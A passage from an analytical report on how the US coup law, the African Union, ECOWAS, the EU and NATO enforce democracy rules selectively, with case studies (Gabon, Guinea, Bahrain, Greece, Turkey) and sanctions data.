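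The main alternative explanation for the waiver is Gabon's promise of elections, which Africa Confidential links to the change in policy. The junta had kept to its plans better than the rulers of Mali or Burkina Faso. But it had published its timetable in November 2023, nine months before the waiver, and the concern about China fits the timing better. In 2023 officials had also considered a waiver for nonlethal aid to Burkina Faso's army. Crisis Group reports that they argued for it on the grounds of limiting Russian influence, not democratic progress.

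Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Oligui in Washington on 1 October 2024. The U.S. State Department then promised Gabon patrol vessels and help with port security. The EastAfrican's *US resumes business as usual with junta-led Gabon, as in Chad* (2024) noted that Gabon was still suspended from the African Union and that Oligui had not yet said whether he would run for president.

Oligui ran in April 2025 and won 94.85 per cent of the vote. On 29 May the State Department announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had certified that Gabon had a democratically elected government, which ended the ban. AFP reported that international observers had found no major irregularities. Africanews' *African Union ends Gabon suspension after Oligui election* (2025) described him as "virtually unchallenged".

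### Elected coup leaders and the African Union

The table sets the three takeovers beside the main coups in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso in the same period.

| Takeover | African Union suspension | US coup determination | Back in the African Union by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad, April 2021 | None | None | Never suspended |
| Mali, May 2021 | 1 June 2021 | Ban in force since the 2020 coup | No |
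| Guinea, September 2021 | 10 September 2021 | 2021 | Yes, January 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | 31 January 2022 | 18 February 2022 | No |
| Niger, July 2023 | 22 August 2023 | 10 October 2023 | No |
| Gabon, August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 23 October 2023 | Yes, April 2025 |

Apart from Chad, the African Union suspended all of these countries, including three that were fighting jihadist insurgencies. It took almost four weeks to suspend Niger, while members disagreed about ECOWAS's threat of force, and one day to suspend Gabon.

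The African Union readmitted Gabon and Guinea after their coup leaders won elections, although article 25(4) of the African Charter barred both men from standing. In its *Communique from the 1277th Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2025), the African Union Peace and Security Council congratulated Oligui and lifted Gabon's suspension under article 26, which allows this once the situation that led to the suspension is resolved. The Council did not mention article 25(4), but it asked for a study of the causes of coups so that the Union could apply its rules with "a sense of equity". The African Union Peace and Security Council (2026) readmitted Guinea in similar terms on 22 January.

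Guinea's transition gave the Council more reason to object. The junta's own transition charter had barred its members from standing for election. A new constitution, approved by referendum in September 2025, dropped this bar and lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven (Happi, 2026, *Electoral Legitimisation of Military Coups in Gabon and Guinea*). Mamadi Doumbouya, who had led the coup, won the December election with nearly 87 per cent of the vote. Africanews' *Guinea* (2026) reported that a civil society group called the election a "charade" and that opposition candidates alleged widespread irregularities. ECOWAS also lifted its remaining sanctions.

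Strategic value does not explain these readmissions well, because neither country had nearly as much influence in the Union as Egypt did when it returned under its coup leader in 2014. Dersso gives more weight to the difficulty of cooperating on anything else while so many members are under long suspensions. He also thinks the rule lost authority because the Union did so little about presidents who manipulated term limits. Since 2014 the Union has in practice accepted coup leaders who hold and win an election, and kept out those who do not hold one. This practice breaks the charter but is fairly consistent, and the clearest case of selective enforcement is still the decision not to suspend Chad.

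Dersso argued in 2025 that member governments could not mean to abandon article 25(4), because that would encourage their own armies to overthrow them. He thought the lapses might be an aberration, but Guinea's readmission nine months later made this harder to believe. At the end of August 2026, the Union's envoy for Mali and the Sahel was in Libreville during celebrations of the third anniversary of Gabon's coup. *L'UA qualifie la transition politique du Gabon de «modèle d'excellence»* (Agence Afrique, 2026) reports that, according to the Gabonese presidency, the envoy called the country's transition a "model of excellence".

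Happi fears that this practice will encourage more coups. Dersso and Shewadeg (2025) share that fear in *Coup d'état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies*, which counts eleven coups in nine African states since 2020. The incentive is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it, because Mali's first coup of the period came before the Chad decision and nearly all the others came before the Union readmitted Gabon. Neither work identifies an officer who acted because he expected the Union's forgiveness.

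### Why three states left ECOWAS

On 28 January 2024, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced they were leaving ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States. Their exit took effect a year later. In a joint statement, they accused the bloc of acting under the influence of foreign powers, of failing to help them against terrorism, and of imposing "illegal, illegitimate, inhumane and irresponsible sanctions".

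The charge of foreign influence was mainly against France, and France's different responses to Chad and Mali in 2021 partly supported it. But ECOWAS had made no decision about Chad, which is not a member. Malian leaders could instead accuse ECOWAS of a double standard in its treatment of elected presidents. In September 2022 Mali's acting prime minister, Colonel Abdoulaye Maïga, attacked Côte d'Ivoire's president, Alassane Ouattara, at the UN General Assembly for holding on to power through a third term. Maïga had an obvious motive for raising the subject, but the facts supported him. ECOWAS had punished neither Ouattara nor Guinea's Alpha Condé for winning third terms in 2020, and its members had dropped a proposal for a regional two-term limit in 2015.

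ECOWAS also punished some coups much more harshly than others. In January 2022, after Mali's junta proposed delaying elections for up to five years, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. It took similar steps against Niger within days of the 2023 coup and threatened to invade, while Nigeria cut off much of Niger's electricity. ECOWAS suspended Burkina Faso from its decision-making bodies but never imposed economic sanctions on it.

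A wish to escape economic sanctions could therefore explain Niger's departure, but not the other two. ECOWAS had lifted its economic sanctions on Mali in July 2022. It lifted most of its economic sanctions on Niger in February 2024, less than a month after the announcement, but none of the three states reversed its decision to leave.

The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had a stronger interest in escaping election deadlines. ECOWAS had pressed Mali to hold a presidential vote in February 2024 and Burkina Faso to hold elections by that July, but neither did. Burkina Faso's rulers extended their rule by five years in May 2024. Niger's leader took a five-year term in March 2025, and Mali's took a renewable five-year term that July, both without an election.

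Their choice of which organisation to leave also suggests that unequal treatment was not their main grievance. The African Union had suspended all three after sparing Chad, so they had more reason to complain about it than about ECOWAS. But they did not leave the Union, whose suspension did them little harm. Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Union's Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, travelled to Bamako in July 2026 to seek Mali's return through dialogue. The three also stayed in the West African currency union, which had joined the sanctions on Mali and Niger, although leaving it would have meant replacing their currency.

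### Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau

The African Union applied its rule quickly to the two successful coups of late 2025. In Madagascar, an army unit sided with young people protesting over water and power cuts, and on 14 October its commander took power from President Andry Rajoelina. The Union suspended the country the next day. It did not accept the protests as an excuse for the takeover, just as it had not at first in Egypt. In Guinea-Bissau, officers seized power on 26 November, the day before election results were due, and the Union suspended the country within two days. Dersso and Shewadeg believe the sitting president arranged that coup to avoid defeat.

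*Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?*, by the African security think tank ISS, states that the Council "consistently suspended" offending members during the coups of 2019 to 2025. That is true of the eight countries it lists, but the list omits Chad. The two new cases are not enough to tell whether the Union would now suspend a country as useful as Chad was in 2021, because neither country plays a comparable part in regional security.

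ECOWAS only threatened force after the coup in Niger, but it ordered troops to Benin when soldiers tried to overthrow the government there on 7 December 2025. Nigeria sent fighter jets against the mutineers the same day. However, Benin's president was still in office and had asked for help, while Niger's was held by an army that had united behind the coup.

Guinea-Bissau's rulers have since postponed the elections from 2026 to 2028. *Guinée-Bissau : l'Union africaine rejette le report des élections à 2028* (Bella, 2026) reported on 1 December that the African Union had rejected the delay and called for an inclusive national dialogue and the restoration of political freedoms. The African Union had also ruled out any extension of Chad's transition, but did nothing when Chad's rulers extended it by two years.

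## Gulf monarchies and NATO's undemocratic members: allies the clauses did not reach

In most of the cases so far, enforcers had to decide how to respond to a state that had broken a rule or arguably had. They face no such decision about other valued states that the rules do not cover. The US coup law protects only "duly elected" leaders, so the kings and emirs of the Gulf cannot break it however they govern. NATO's founding treaty names democracy among the alliance's principles but contains no procedure for suspending a member that abandons it. Portugal, Greece and Turkey all spent years in the alliance as dictatorships.

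A selective rule is one whose terms leave out valued states. In selective application, the terms cover a valued state but the enforcer spares it. Comparing how similar violations were treated can expose selective application but not a selective rule, because states outside the rule cannot violate it. Critics have to ask instead why the governments that wrote the rule left those states out.

### Bahrain in 2011

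Protests for political reform began in Bahrain in mid-February 2011. Most of the kingdom's citizens are Shia Muslims, while the royal family is Sunni. In March the king declared a state of emergency, and Saudi Arabia sent in 1,500 Gulf troops to help end the uprising. The Christian Science Monitor's *US resumes arms sales to Bahrain. Activists feel abandoned* reported that the crackdown had killed more than 50 people. Amnesty International had counted 60 deaths by May 2012, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

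The coup law did not apply because nobody deposed the prime minister, the king's uncle, who had held the post since 1971 without being elected to it. American law also bars arms sales to governments that engage in a consistent pattern of gross human rights abuses, whether or not they are elected, but presidents have rarely invoked that provision. President Barack Obama's administration could therefore choose how to respond.

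The Obama administration at first planned to sell Bahrain more weapons, and on 14 September 2011 the Pentagon notified Congress of a $53 million sale of 44 armoured Humvees and about 300 missiles. Lawmakers and human rights groups objected, and a month later the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. delays arms sale to Bahrain amid 'Arab Spring' crackdown* (2011) reported that the administration had agreed to delay the sale. Liang's *Bahrain Arms Sale Conditioned on Review* reported that a State Department official had told Senator Ron Wyden the sale would depend on the outcome of an inquiry into the crackdown. The king had appointed the inquiry, but foreign jurists ran it. In November they found that the security forces had used excessive force and tortured detainees.

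The administration released some of the equipment on 11 May 2012, the week Bahrain's crown prince visited Washington. The State Department said these items were for external defence. DW reported that the Humvees, the missiles and nearly everything meant for the Interior Ministry stayed on hold. Al Defaiya's *US To Resume Some Military Sales to Bahrain* (2012) also lists tear gas and stun grenades among the items withheld. A congressional staffer quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Plans to Sell Bahrain More Arms* doubted that the released items were only for external defence, but was not certain that any of them would help control crowds.

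In June 2015 the State Department lifted the remaining hold on security assistance to Bahrain's armed forces. It cited some progress on human rights and Bahrain's help against Islamic State. Two weeks earlier, a Bahraini court had sentenced Ali Salman, the leader of the main opposition party, to four years in prison.

The hold was a real but limited penalty. The United States had kept its Gulf naval headquarters in Bahrain for more than 60 years and saw the country as central to deterring Iran. The base operated throughout the crisis, some arms deliveries continued, and Washington imposed no sanctions on Bahraini officials over the crackdown.

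The EU imposed no sanctions on Bahrain either, although it had just punished a similar crackdown in Belarus. In December 2010 Belarusian police broke up protests against a rigged presidential election. On 31 January 2011 the EU imposed travel bans and asset freezes on more than 150 people, citing the fraud and the repression. Bahrain's security forces began killing protesters less than three weeks later, and the death toll was far higher than in Belarus.

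The EU could point to two differences between Bahrain and Belarus. Bahrain, unlike Belarus, had not recently rigged a presidential election, but only because Bahrainis do not elect their ruler. The king's inquiry was a better reason for restraint, since Belarus held nothing like it, but he did not appoint it until late June, more than four months after the first deaths. It therefore cannot explain why the EU imposed no sanctions before then. No clause obliged the EU to impose sanctions in either case, so Bahrain is evidence only that the EU used a discretionary power selectively.

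Western governments sanction countries with sudden, dramatic violations more often than countries with hardly any democracy, according to *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), the German research institute GIGA's summary of a study by von Soest and Wahman. This pattern favours absolute monarchies, which have no elected leader to depose in a coup and no national leadership election to rig. It does not explain the response to Bahrain, where the violation was sudden and widely reported.

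This restraint was still in place in November 2025, when Shea said in *Human Rights Watch Remarks to European Parliament Trade Committee* (2025) that no person or organisation from the Gulf monarchies was under EU human rights sanctions. Bahrain was still holding two EU citizens whom Human Rights Watch counts among the country's political prisoners and rights defenders. One of them, the Danish citizen Abdulhadi al-Khawaja, had been in prison since the 2011 crackdown.

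### The human rights clause in EU trade talks with the Gulf

The EU's essential elements clause could cover a monarchy, because a government can breach it without a coup. But it binds only states that have signed an agreement containing it. The EU's 1988 cooperation agreement with the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) predates the EU's use of such clauses.

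Talks on a free trade agreement followed, but the Gulf side suspended them in December 2008. Abdulmalik Al-Hinai, a senior official in Oman's economy ministry, said the two sides had settled everything except the human rights clause, according to TradeArabia's *Political row stalled Gulf-EU trade talks* (2008). The EU wanted an article allowing either side to take "necessary actions as per international law" if the other violated principles of human rights and democracy. The Gulf states wanted to add that the agreement would not weaken their domestic laws. Al-Hinai said the Gulf states had agreed on a text with France, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, but the European Commission had rejected it. The European Parliament had demanded an enforceable suspension clause in April 2008, according to FIDH's *Open letter in view of the EU GCC*.

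Other officials put more of the blame on trade. The Saudi coordinator of the talks named two main causes, the EU's political demands and a dispute over export duties, according to Dawn's *GCC suspends free trade talks with EU* (2008). Benita Ferrero-Waldner, the EU's external relations commissioner, said in 2009 that "the main obstacle is about exports", Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Youngs's *Impasse in Euro-Gulf Relations* lists both the clause and ungenerous European trade offers among the Gulf states' complaints.

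Each side had reason to prefer its own version. Gulf governments could present a dispute about the clause as a defence of their sovereignty, while the EU would rather not admit that it had lost a trade deal over its principles. According to Gulf Weekly, ministers tried several wordings in 2009 and still could not agree on suspension, so the clause was at least a serious obstacle.

The Commission kept insisting on the clause although European exporters stood to gain from a deal, which counts against the view that the EU drops its conditions whenever a partner is rich enough. The Gulf states had little to fear from the clause in practice. Van Elsuwege and De Coninck, in *The effectiveness of human rights clauses in EU trade agreements*, found that the EU had taken measures under such clauses over human rights in only a few cases, mainly against African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The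 Gulf states never signed the clause, so it did not bind them, and trade continued anyway, reaching $197 billion in 2024.

The EU has since switched to offering individual Gulf states their own trade agreements. It announced talks with the United Arab Emirates in April 2025, and the following month the Commission proposed negotiating instructions for all six countries. Under the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision concerning new negotiating directives* (2025), the agreements should "exclusively contain provisions related to trade and investment related areas". The instructions name only the Paris Agreement on climate change as an essential element. They also call for provisions to "promote" human rights and labour standards, but not for a right to suspend trade benefits over political repression. Member states' ambassadors approved negotiating instructions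 on 27 June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves negotiating mandates for trade agreements* (2025).

The human rights clause may have moved to another agreement. The EU sometimes puts its political conditions in a separate treaty and links the trade deal to it, as it did with South Korea. In 2025 the Council of the EU took up a mandate for a Strategic Partnership Agreement with each Gulf state. The EU and the Emirates began negotiating theirs in December, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint EU-UAE Statement on the Launch of the SPA Negotiations* (2025).

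That agreement would put real pressure on the Emirates only if it made democracy and human rights essential elements and let the EU suspend trade benefits after a breach. If the trade agreement comes into force first, the EU will have given up its best means of getting the Emirates to accept such a clause.

For now the EU raises rights mainly in a regular dialogue, where it has linked legal reform to an "enabling environment" for the two agreements, according to *UAE*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Shea called these dialogues unproductive. She wanted the agreements to set deadlines for specific reforms, such as ending the system that ties migrant workers' visas to their employers. She also raised the case of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender sentenced in a mass trial with 84 other people. The courts had upheld his sentence that year.

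Gulf governments still oppose political clauses. In early 2026, the Gulf Cooperation Council's secretary general, Jasem Al Budaiwi, said, "When we discuss trade, we would like to discuss trade," according to Dayanand's *GCC trade talks with EU must stay focused on business*. The EU also wants a deal more than it did in 2008. Luigi Di Maio, its special representative for the Gulf, said that American tariffs had added to the push for new agreements.

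Britain has made it harder for the EU to hold out. Britain's Conservative government dropped human rights from its Gulf trade negotiations, a decision Labour strongly criticised in June 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Joint statement human rights concerns regarding the UK's free trade agreement* (2025). A Labour government concluded the deal on 20 May 2026. EGIC (2026), a think tank on Europe-Gulf relations, judged that the EU was now "playing from behind".

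The European Parliament still has to approve any EU agreement with the Emirates. In September 2026 some of its members warned that the country's human rights record could make approval difficult (Kroet, 2026, *EU-UAE trade talks progress slowly as lawmakers raise human rights concerns*). Negotiators also still disagreed about energy, sustainable development and digital trade, although politicians on both sides had hoped to announce a deal before the end of the year (Rose, 2026, *Europeans hope for 'swift' UAE free trade deal*). The vote gives Parliament real influence, but only until the agreement takes effect. A suspension clause would give the EU some influence afterwards.

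### The Gulf states' ally status

Three Gulf monarchies are "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, the same status Thailand received in 2003. Bahrain has had it since 2002, Kuwait since 2004 and Qatar since March 2022. President Donald Trump said in November 2025 that he would formally add Saudi Arabia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS* (2025). Oman and the Emirates do not have the status, although President Joe Biden named the Emirates a "major defense partner" in 2024.

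The status has no democracy condition. The president must notify Congress in writing at least 30 days before granting it (DLA Piper, 2025), but he does not have to certify anything about how the country chooses its government. The status also does not commit the United States to defend the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *What does it mean for Saudi Arabia*.

Qatar offered the United States other reasons to name it a major non-NATO ally. It hosts Al Udeid air base and has contributed more than $8 billion to develop the base since 2003. It was also the second-largest buyer under the main American programme for selling arms to other governments, with $26 billion in active purchases, according to Arms Control Today's *Colombia, Qatar Named Non-NATO Allies* (2022).

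In other countries, major non-NATO ally status has had little to do with elections. President George W. Bush granted it to Pakistan in 2004, while Musharraf's government still needed yearly waivers of the coup law. Thailand kept it through two coups and Egypt through one.

Kuwait long had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, but in May 2024 its emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The coup law did not apply because Kuwait's emir appoints the prime minister, so no elected head of government lost office. Kuwait also kept its ally status, which had never depended on its being democratic.

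### NATO's dictatorships

NATO's 1949 treaty includes a commitment to democracy. In the preamble, members declare that they are determined to safeguard a civilisation founded on "the principles of democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law". Article 2 commits them to strengthening their free institutions, and article 10 requires new members to be able to further the treaty's principles.

NATO's founders considered and rejected a way to enforce the treaty's democratic principles. According to Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO*, Canada proposed in December 1948 that the alliance's council be able to suspend or expel a member, for example if a communist-dominated government came to power. Most other negotiators were unenthusiastic and did not want to raise questions about how the council would vote. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that a provision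 for expelling members would suggest doubts about them from the start. He argued that the preamble, by describing the members' shared aims, would provide a basis for separation if, say, Italy became communist.

Portugal was a founding member of NATO although António Salazar had ruled it as a dictator since the 1930s. Canada had misgivings about admitting either Portugal or Spain, which was also a dictatorship. The founders invited Portugal for strategic reasons, above all the Azores, which were valuable for moving forces across the Atlantic. Spain did not join until 1982, after it had become a democracy.

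Strategic value does not explain well why NATO's founders admitted Portugal but not Spain, since the United States wanted bases in Spain too and obtained them through a separate agreement in 1953. European governments objected much more strongly to Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, who had come to power with help from Hitler and Mussolini, than to Portugal's António Salazar, who had let Britain and the United States use the Azores during the Second World War. Political objections could therefore keep a useful dictatorship out, but the founders did not exclude every dictatorship on those grounds.

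Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952. Both had elected governments at the time, but the reason given in the accession protocol published by NATO was that their membership would improve the security of the North Atlantic area. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) also describes their admission as a way to strengthen the alliance's defences.

In April 1967, army officers seized power in Greece. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted NATO to denounce the junta and the Portuguese dictatorship, according to *How to Deal with Authoritarianism Inside NATO* (Samp 2017). They pressed for independent investigations into human rights abuses and an end to arms sales, and some called for expulsion.

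The United States, Britain and West Germany led the opposition and mostly succeeded. Some of the larger allies needed air and naval bases in these countries, and they worried about the growing Soviet presence in the Mediterranean. They also feared that if they punished one dictatorship, they would have to punish the others to avoid a double standard. Walt Rostow, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wanted to "separate our NATO relationship from our disapproval of domestic Greek politics".

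NATO members once considered an alliance report that recommended immediate arms sales to Greece and Turkey, and Greece's military junta threatened to leave NATO if they did not approve it. Denmark and Norway eventually let the report through with their objections in a footnote. By contrast, the Council of Europe, a human rights body whose statute allows suspension, put so much pressure on the junta that Greece withdrew in December 1969 to avoid a vote it expected to lose.

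The Greek and Portuguese dictatorships both fell in 1974, for reasons that had little to do with NATO. Greece's new civilian government then withdrew its forces from NATO's military command until 1980. Samp treats the withdrawal as a consequence of NATO having tolerated the junta. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus that summer was probably the larger cause, because Greece announced the withdrawal on the day Turkey began its second offensive there. But many Greeks also resented their allies' dealings with the junta.

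Turkey's army had forced out governments in 1960 and 1971, and on 12 September 1980 it took power again. The generals dissolved parliament and ruled until an election in November 1983. NATO did not penalise Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union and had become more valuable after the United States lost its listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution. The coup also helped the alliance, because the generals dropped Turkey's objections to Greece rejoining its military command, which Greece did that October. The US coup law, which restricts aid after a military coup, did not yet exist.

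### Whether a body can selectively enforce a promise it never made

NATO's defenders can say that it never promised to act against an undemocratic member, so nobody can fairly accuse it of selective enforcement. This is right about how the alliance treated existing members. Portugal, Greece and Turkey all stayed in NATO while undemocratic, and the alliance did not expel an unimportant dictatorship while sparing a useful one.

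The argument is weaker if NATO's members had the power to act and chose not to use it. The Just Security article argues that they have this power. It treats democracy as part of the treaty's object and purpose, so a member that systematically abandoned democracy could commit a material breach. The other members could then unanimously suspend the treaty for that country. The Vienna Convention, which sets out this rule, did not come into force until 1980, but most international lawyers consider the rule older. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee similarly reported in 1949 that members would no longer have to assist a member that persistently violated the treaty's principles.

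NATO officials read the treaty more narrowly. In April 2026 Reuters reported that an internal Pentagon email listed suspending Spain as an option for punishing allies that had not supported the American war in Iran. A NATO official replied that the treaty "does not foresee any provision" for suspension or expulsion, according to Kyiv Post's *NATO Says No Mechanism to Expel Members After US Debate Over Spain*. Euronews (2026) called the idea legally impossible. Even if Just Security is right, members would be allowed but not required to act, and any of the other allies could block action.

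The debates of 1948 and 1949 suggest that the founders treated the commitment to democracy largely as a commitment against communism. Canada, Acheson and the senators all worried about a communist takeover, and they discussed how the alliance might part with a communist member while admitting an anti-communist dictatorship. Portugal was such a dictatorship and a founding member, which makes the treaty a good example of a selective rule.

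Britain's treatment of the Greek junta depended on the organisation. It helped shield the junta from criticism in NATO, but in 1969 it was prepared to vote to suspend Greece from the Council of Europe. Unlike NATO, the Council had a suspension procedure. It also had no bases in Greece to lose, so the comparison does not establish whether NATO would have used such a procedure if it had one.

A rule that leaves out strategically valued states can still be fair. One test is whether there is a good reason for the rule's limits that would apply even if those states had no strategic value. The US coup law does fairly well here. A coup has a date and identifiable culprits, and a ban on aid may deter officers from attempting one. The law also does not cover Eswatini, an absolute monarchy in southern Africa with little strategic importance, so it was not drafted just to protect the Gulf.

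Dropping the human rights clause altogether from the EU's agreements with the Emirates would make EU trade policy worse, because the EU would be making an exception for a state whose energy and investment it wants. It has sought such clauses in its broad agreements with other countries since the mid-1990s.

The distinction also affects what reformers should ask for. If the law had required the State Department to decide within 30 days whether a coup had occurred, the department would have had to rule on Egypt in 2013, but the deadline would have changed nothing for Bahrain. A rule that covered Bahrain would have to depend on how a country is governed, not only on how its leader lost office, and it would also cover Saudi Arabia, Qatar and many other states that Western governments want as partners.

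## What cross-national data show about who is punished

Egypt, Thailand and Chad attract attention partly because their treatment looked odd. These cases can show how a strategically useful state escapes or softens a penalty, but not how often that happens. Estimating the frequency requires a larger set of cases, including countries that received little attention in Washington or Brussels.

### The record of the US coup law

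Of the 18 events in the table below, 15 come from the Congressional Research Service's 2025 briefing on the coup law and three are the earlier coups in Pakistan, Thailand and Fiji. The list is incomplete because the briefing includes only some of the events where officials did not apply the law and leaves out most applications before 2014.

| Event | Law applied? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1989 | Yes | Ban still in force in September 2025 |
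| Pakistan, 1999 | Yes | Waived from 2001, ended in 2008 |
| Thailand, 2006 | Yes | Ended in February 2008 |
| Fiji, 2006 | Yes | Ended after the 2014 election |
| Honduras, 2009 | No | Officials denied it was a "military coup" but suspended aid |
| Niger, 2010 | No | Officials implied the president was no longer duly elected but suspended aid |
| Egypt, 2013 | No | No finding; some weapons and money withheld |
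| Thailand, 2014 | Yes | Ended in July 2019 |
| Burkina Faso, 2014 | No | Officials spoke of a "popular uprising" |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | No | Other laws already barred the aid |
| Algeria, 2019 | No | No public comment on whether it was a coup |
| Mali, 2020 | Yes | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Burma, 2021 | Yes | Still in force in September 2025, with some aid exempt |
| Chad, 2021 | No | Officials never called it a coup |
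| Guinea, 2021 | Yes | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Burkina Faso, 2022 | Yes | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Niger, 2023 | Yes | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Gabon, 2023 | Yes | Waived for one programme in 2024, ended in 2025 |

Officials applied the law to 11 of the 18 events. Five of the 18 took place in countries that were treaty allies or major non-NATO allies of the United States, or that hosted an acknowledged American base: Honduras in 2009, Egypt in 2013, Niger in 2023 and Thailand twice. Officials applied the law to three of those five (60 per cent) and eight of the other 13 (62 per cent). On this rough count, they applied it about as often to allies and hosts as to other countries.

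Eighteen events are too few to prove much, and the count gives the small sum that Thailand lost in 2014 the same weight as the far larger sum at stake in Egypt. But it does show that valued allies were not the only states to avoid the law. Zimbabwe avoided it in 2017, although it was not an American partner. Burkina Faso, which avoided it before 2022, cooperated with the United States against jihadist groups but mattered far less to Washington than Thailand did. It was no less useful in 2022, when officials did apply the law.

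The way the leader left office predicts the outcome better. In all 11 cases where officials applied the law, soldiers openly removed the leader. The presidents of Burkina Faso, Zimbabwe and Algeria resigned under pressure, and Chad's died. All four had ruled for at least 20 years, and a lawyer could question whether some were duly elected. But officials still applied the law in Gabon, where Ali Bongo's last election was also disputed.

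Egypt's treatment is hard to explain without strategic value. The army openly deposed a freely elected president, yet the United States did not apply the law, nor did it suspend aid across the board as it had in Honduras. The other spared cases can mostly be explained without strategic value, though Chad is less certain because officials may still prefer the reading of ambiguous facts that suits them.

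### Western sanctions from 1990 to 2010

A study of sanctions can cover many more countries, because the United States and the EU can impose them without any clause requiring it. In a 2015 study, Christian von Soest, of GIGA, and Michael Wahman examined the democratic sanctions that the United States and the EU imposed on authoritarian governments between 1990 and 2010. Democratic sanctions are those whose stated aim is to improve democracy or human rights in the target state.

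They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with each of several factors. Each observation is one country in one year, and the event is being under sanctions that year. The method compares countries that differ in, say, foreign investment, while adjusting for other differences, such as income and democracy, but only those the researchers measured.

Coups had by far the clearest effect. In their summary for Good Authority, von Soest and Wahman report that the chance of Western sanctions in a given year rose by 50 percentage points after a coup against a democratically elected leader. Rigged elections also raised the chance, but by less.

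Western interests, as well as the violation itself, helped explain who was sanctioned. Governments with more foreign investment or a more pro-Western foreign policy were significantly less likely to face democratic sanctions, and these were the strongest results among the measures of Western interests. Von Soest and Wahman contrast Zimbabwe, which the West sanctioned after a fraudulent election in 2002, with Egypt, which it did not sanction despite Hosni Mubarak's lopsided victories.

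Alignment mattered most after weaker provocations such as disputed elections, probably because a government wanting to spare a friend can question whether fraud changed an election result but can hardly deny that soldiers arrested the president. A clause limited to coups therefore probably leaves less room for favouritism than one that covers every kind of democratic decline. Because coups are hard to dispute, the State Department's refusal to decide whether one had occurred in Egypt in 2013 is more striking.

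The investment result is harder to interpret. It may show that Western governments protect their companies. But investors also avoid countries with unstable politics and collapsing economies, and von Soest and Wahman found that such countries attract sanctions for other reasons. The working paper that preceded their article counted investment from all countries, not just Western ones, so its measure reflected integration in the world economy more than Western money at risk.

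### Why weak states attract sanctions

In that 2013 working paper, von Soest and Wahman had put much more weight on vulnerability. They argued that leaders in Washington and Brussels want credit at home for responding to repression but fear the embarrassment of failed sanctions. In their account, these leaders therefore choose targets that are poor, unstable or dependent on them, where pressure seems likely to work and do little damage to their own interests.

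The paper covered about 2,080 country-years and counted a state as authoritarian if it scored below 7.5 on a 10-point democracy scale. The United States had democratic sanctions in place in 267 of those country-years and the EU in 167. The two often chose different targets. The United States had democratic sanctions in only 62 per cent of the country-years in which the EU did.

The next table gives some of the paper's estimates for the United States. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the yearly chance of democratic sanctions against an otherwise average state that was not under them the year before. The last column uses one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ.

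| Factor | From lowest to highest value | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations shared with the United States | +9.9 | +0.6 |
| Income per person | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| Inflation | +59.8 | +0.1 |
| Foreign investment | −28.6 | −0.4 |

The first column exaggerates how much these factors usually matter. Only extreme hyperinflation would raise the chance by close to 60 points, and a more typical difference in inflation changed it by a tenth of a point. Most effects in the last column are small because the United States rarely imposes new democratic sanctions on an average authoritarian state in any one year.

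The estimates for the EU are less reliable. More protests significantly raised the chance of European sanctions, but the maximum increase is 2.5 per cent in the paper's text and 59 percentage points in its table. Foreign investment was associated with slightly more European sanctions in the main sample, the opposite of the American result.

States that belonged to more political organisations with the United States or the EU were more likely to face their sanctions. This finding fits least well with the idea that senders simply spare friends and punish enemies. Von Soest and Wahman also found that states receiving more American aid were more likely to face American sanctions. They read such ties as dependence, which gives the sender something to withdraw. For the United States, the result on shared organisations may partly reflect geography, since most states in the Americas share regional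 bodies with it and Washington pays close attention to them.

These findings are consistent with the 2015 result on alignment, because a state can depend on the West without supporting its foreign policy. The working paper did not measure alignment. Together, the two versions suggest that Western governments punish a state more often if it depends on them and less often if it supports their foreign policy.

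Niger's dependence on aid made it an easy target for sanctions when Colonel Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara seized power in January 1996. Income per person was about $200 a year, and France was paying for almost half the national budget. The EU suspended all development cooperation except humanitarian aid. Maïnassara then shortened the transition and held an election that July, which he won after breaking a promise not to stand. Niger's dependence may have hastened the vote, but it did not remove him from power.

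Niger was one of five cases that von Soest and Wahman chose because adding vulnerability to their model sharply raised the predicted chance of sanctions. Another was Pakistan in 1999, where the coup sanctions withdrew almost nothing. Because the model records only whether sanctions were in place, Pakistan still counts as a success for the theory. Von Soest and Wahman call Pakistan's vulnerability "more ambivalent" than that of the other cases.

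Explanations based on vulnerability and strategic value predict different treatment of a state that is both weak and useful. In July 2013, Egypt was a promising target by most of the paper's measures, but the United States did not apply the coup law. Gulf money made Egypt less vulnerable, but most of it arrived after the coup. Egypt therefore fits the strategic explanation better.

### An ally and a non-ally compared

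Estimating how much an alliance protects a state requires an explicit measure of alliances. *Discriminatory coercion* (Schneider, Weber and Invernizzi 2025) counts a state as an American ally if it had a defence pact with the United States. The study covers all American and EU economic sanctions from 1989 to 2015, including those over issues other than democracy, such as nuclear weapons. American sanctions were in place in 901 of its 5,077 country-years (18 per cent), and EU sanctions in 438 (9 per cent).

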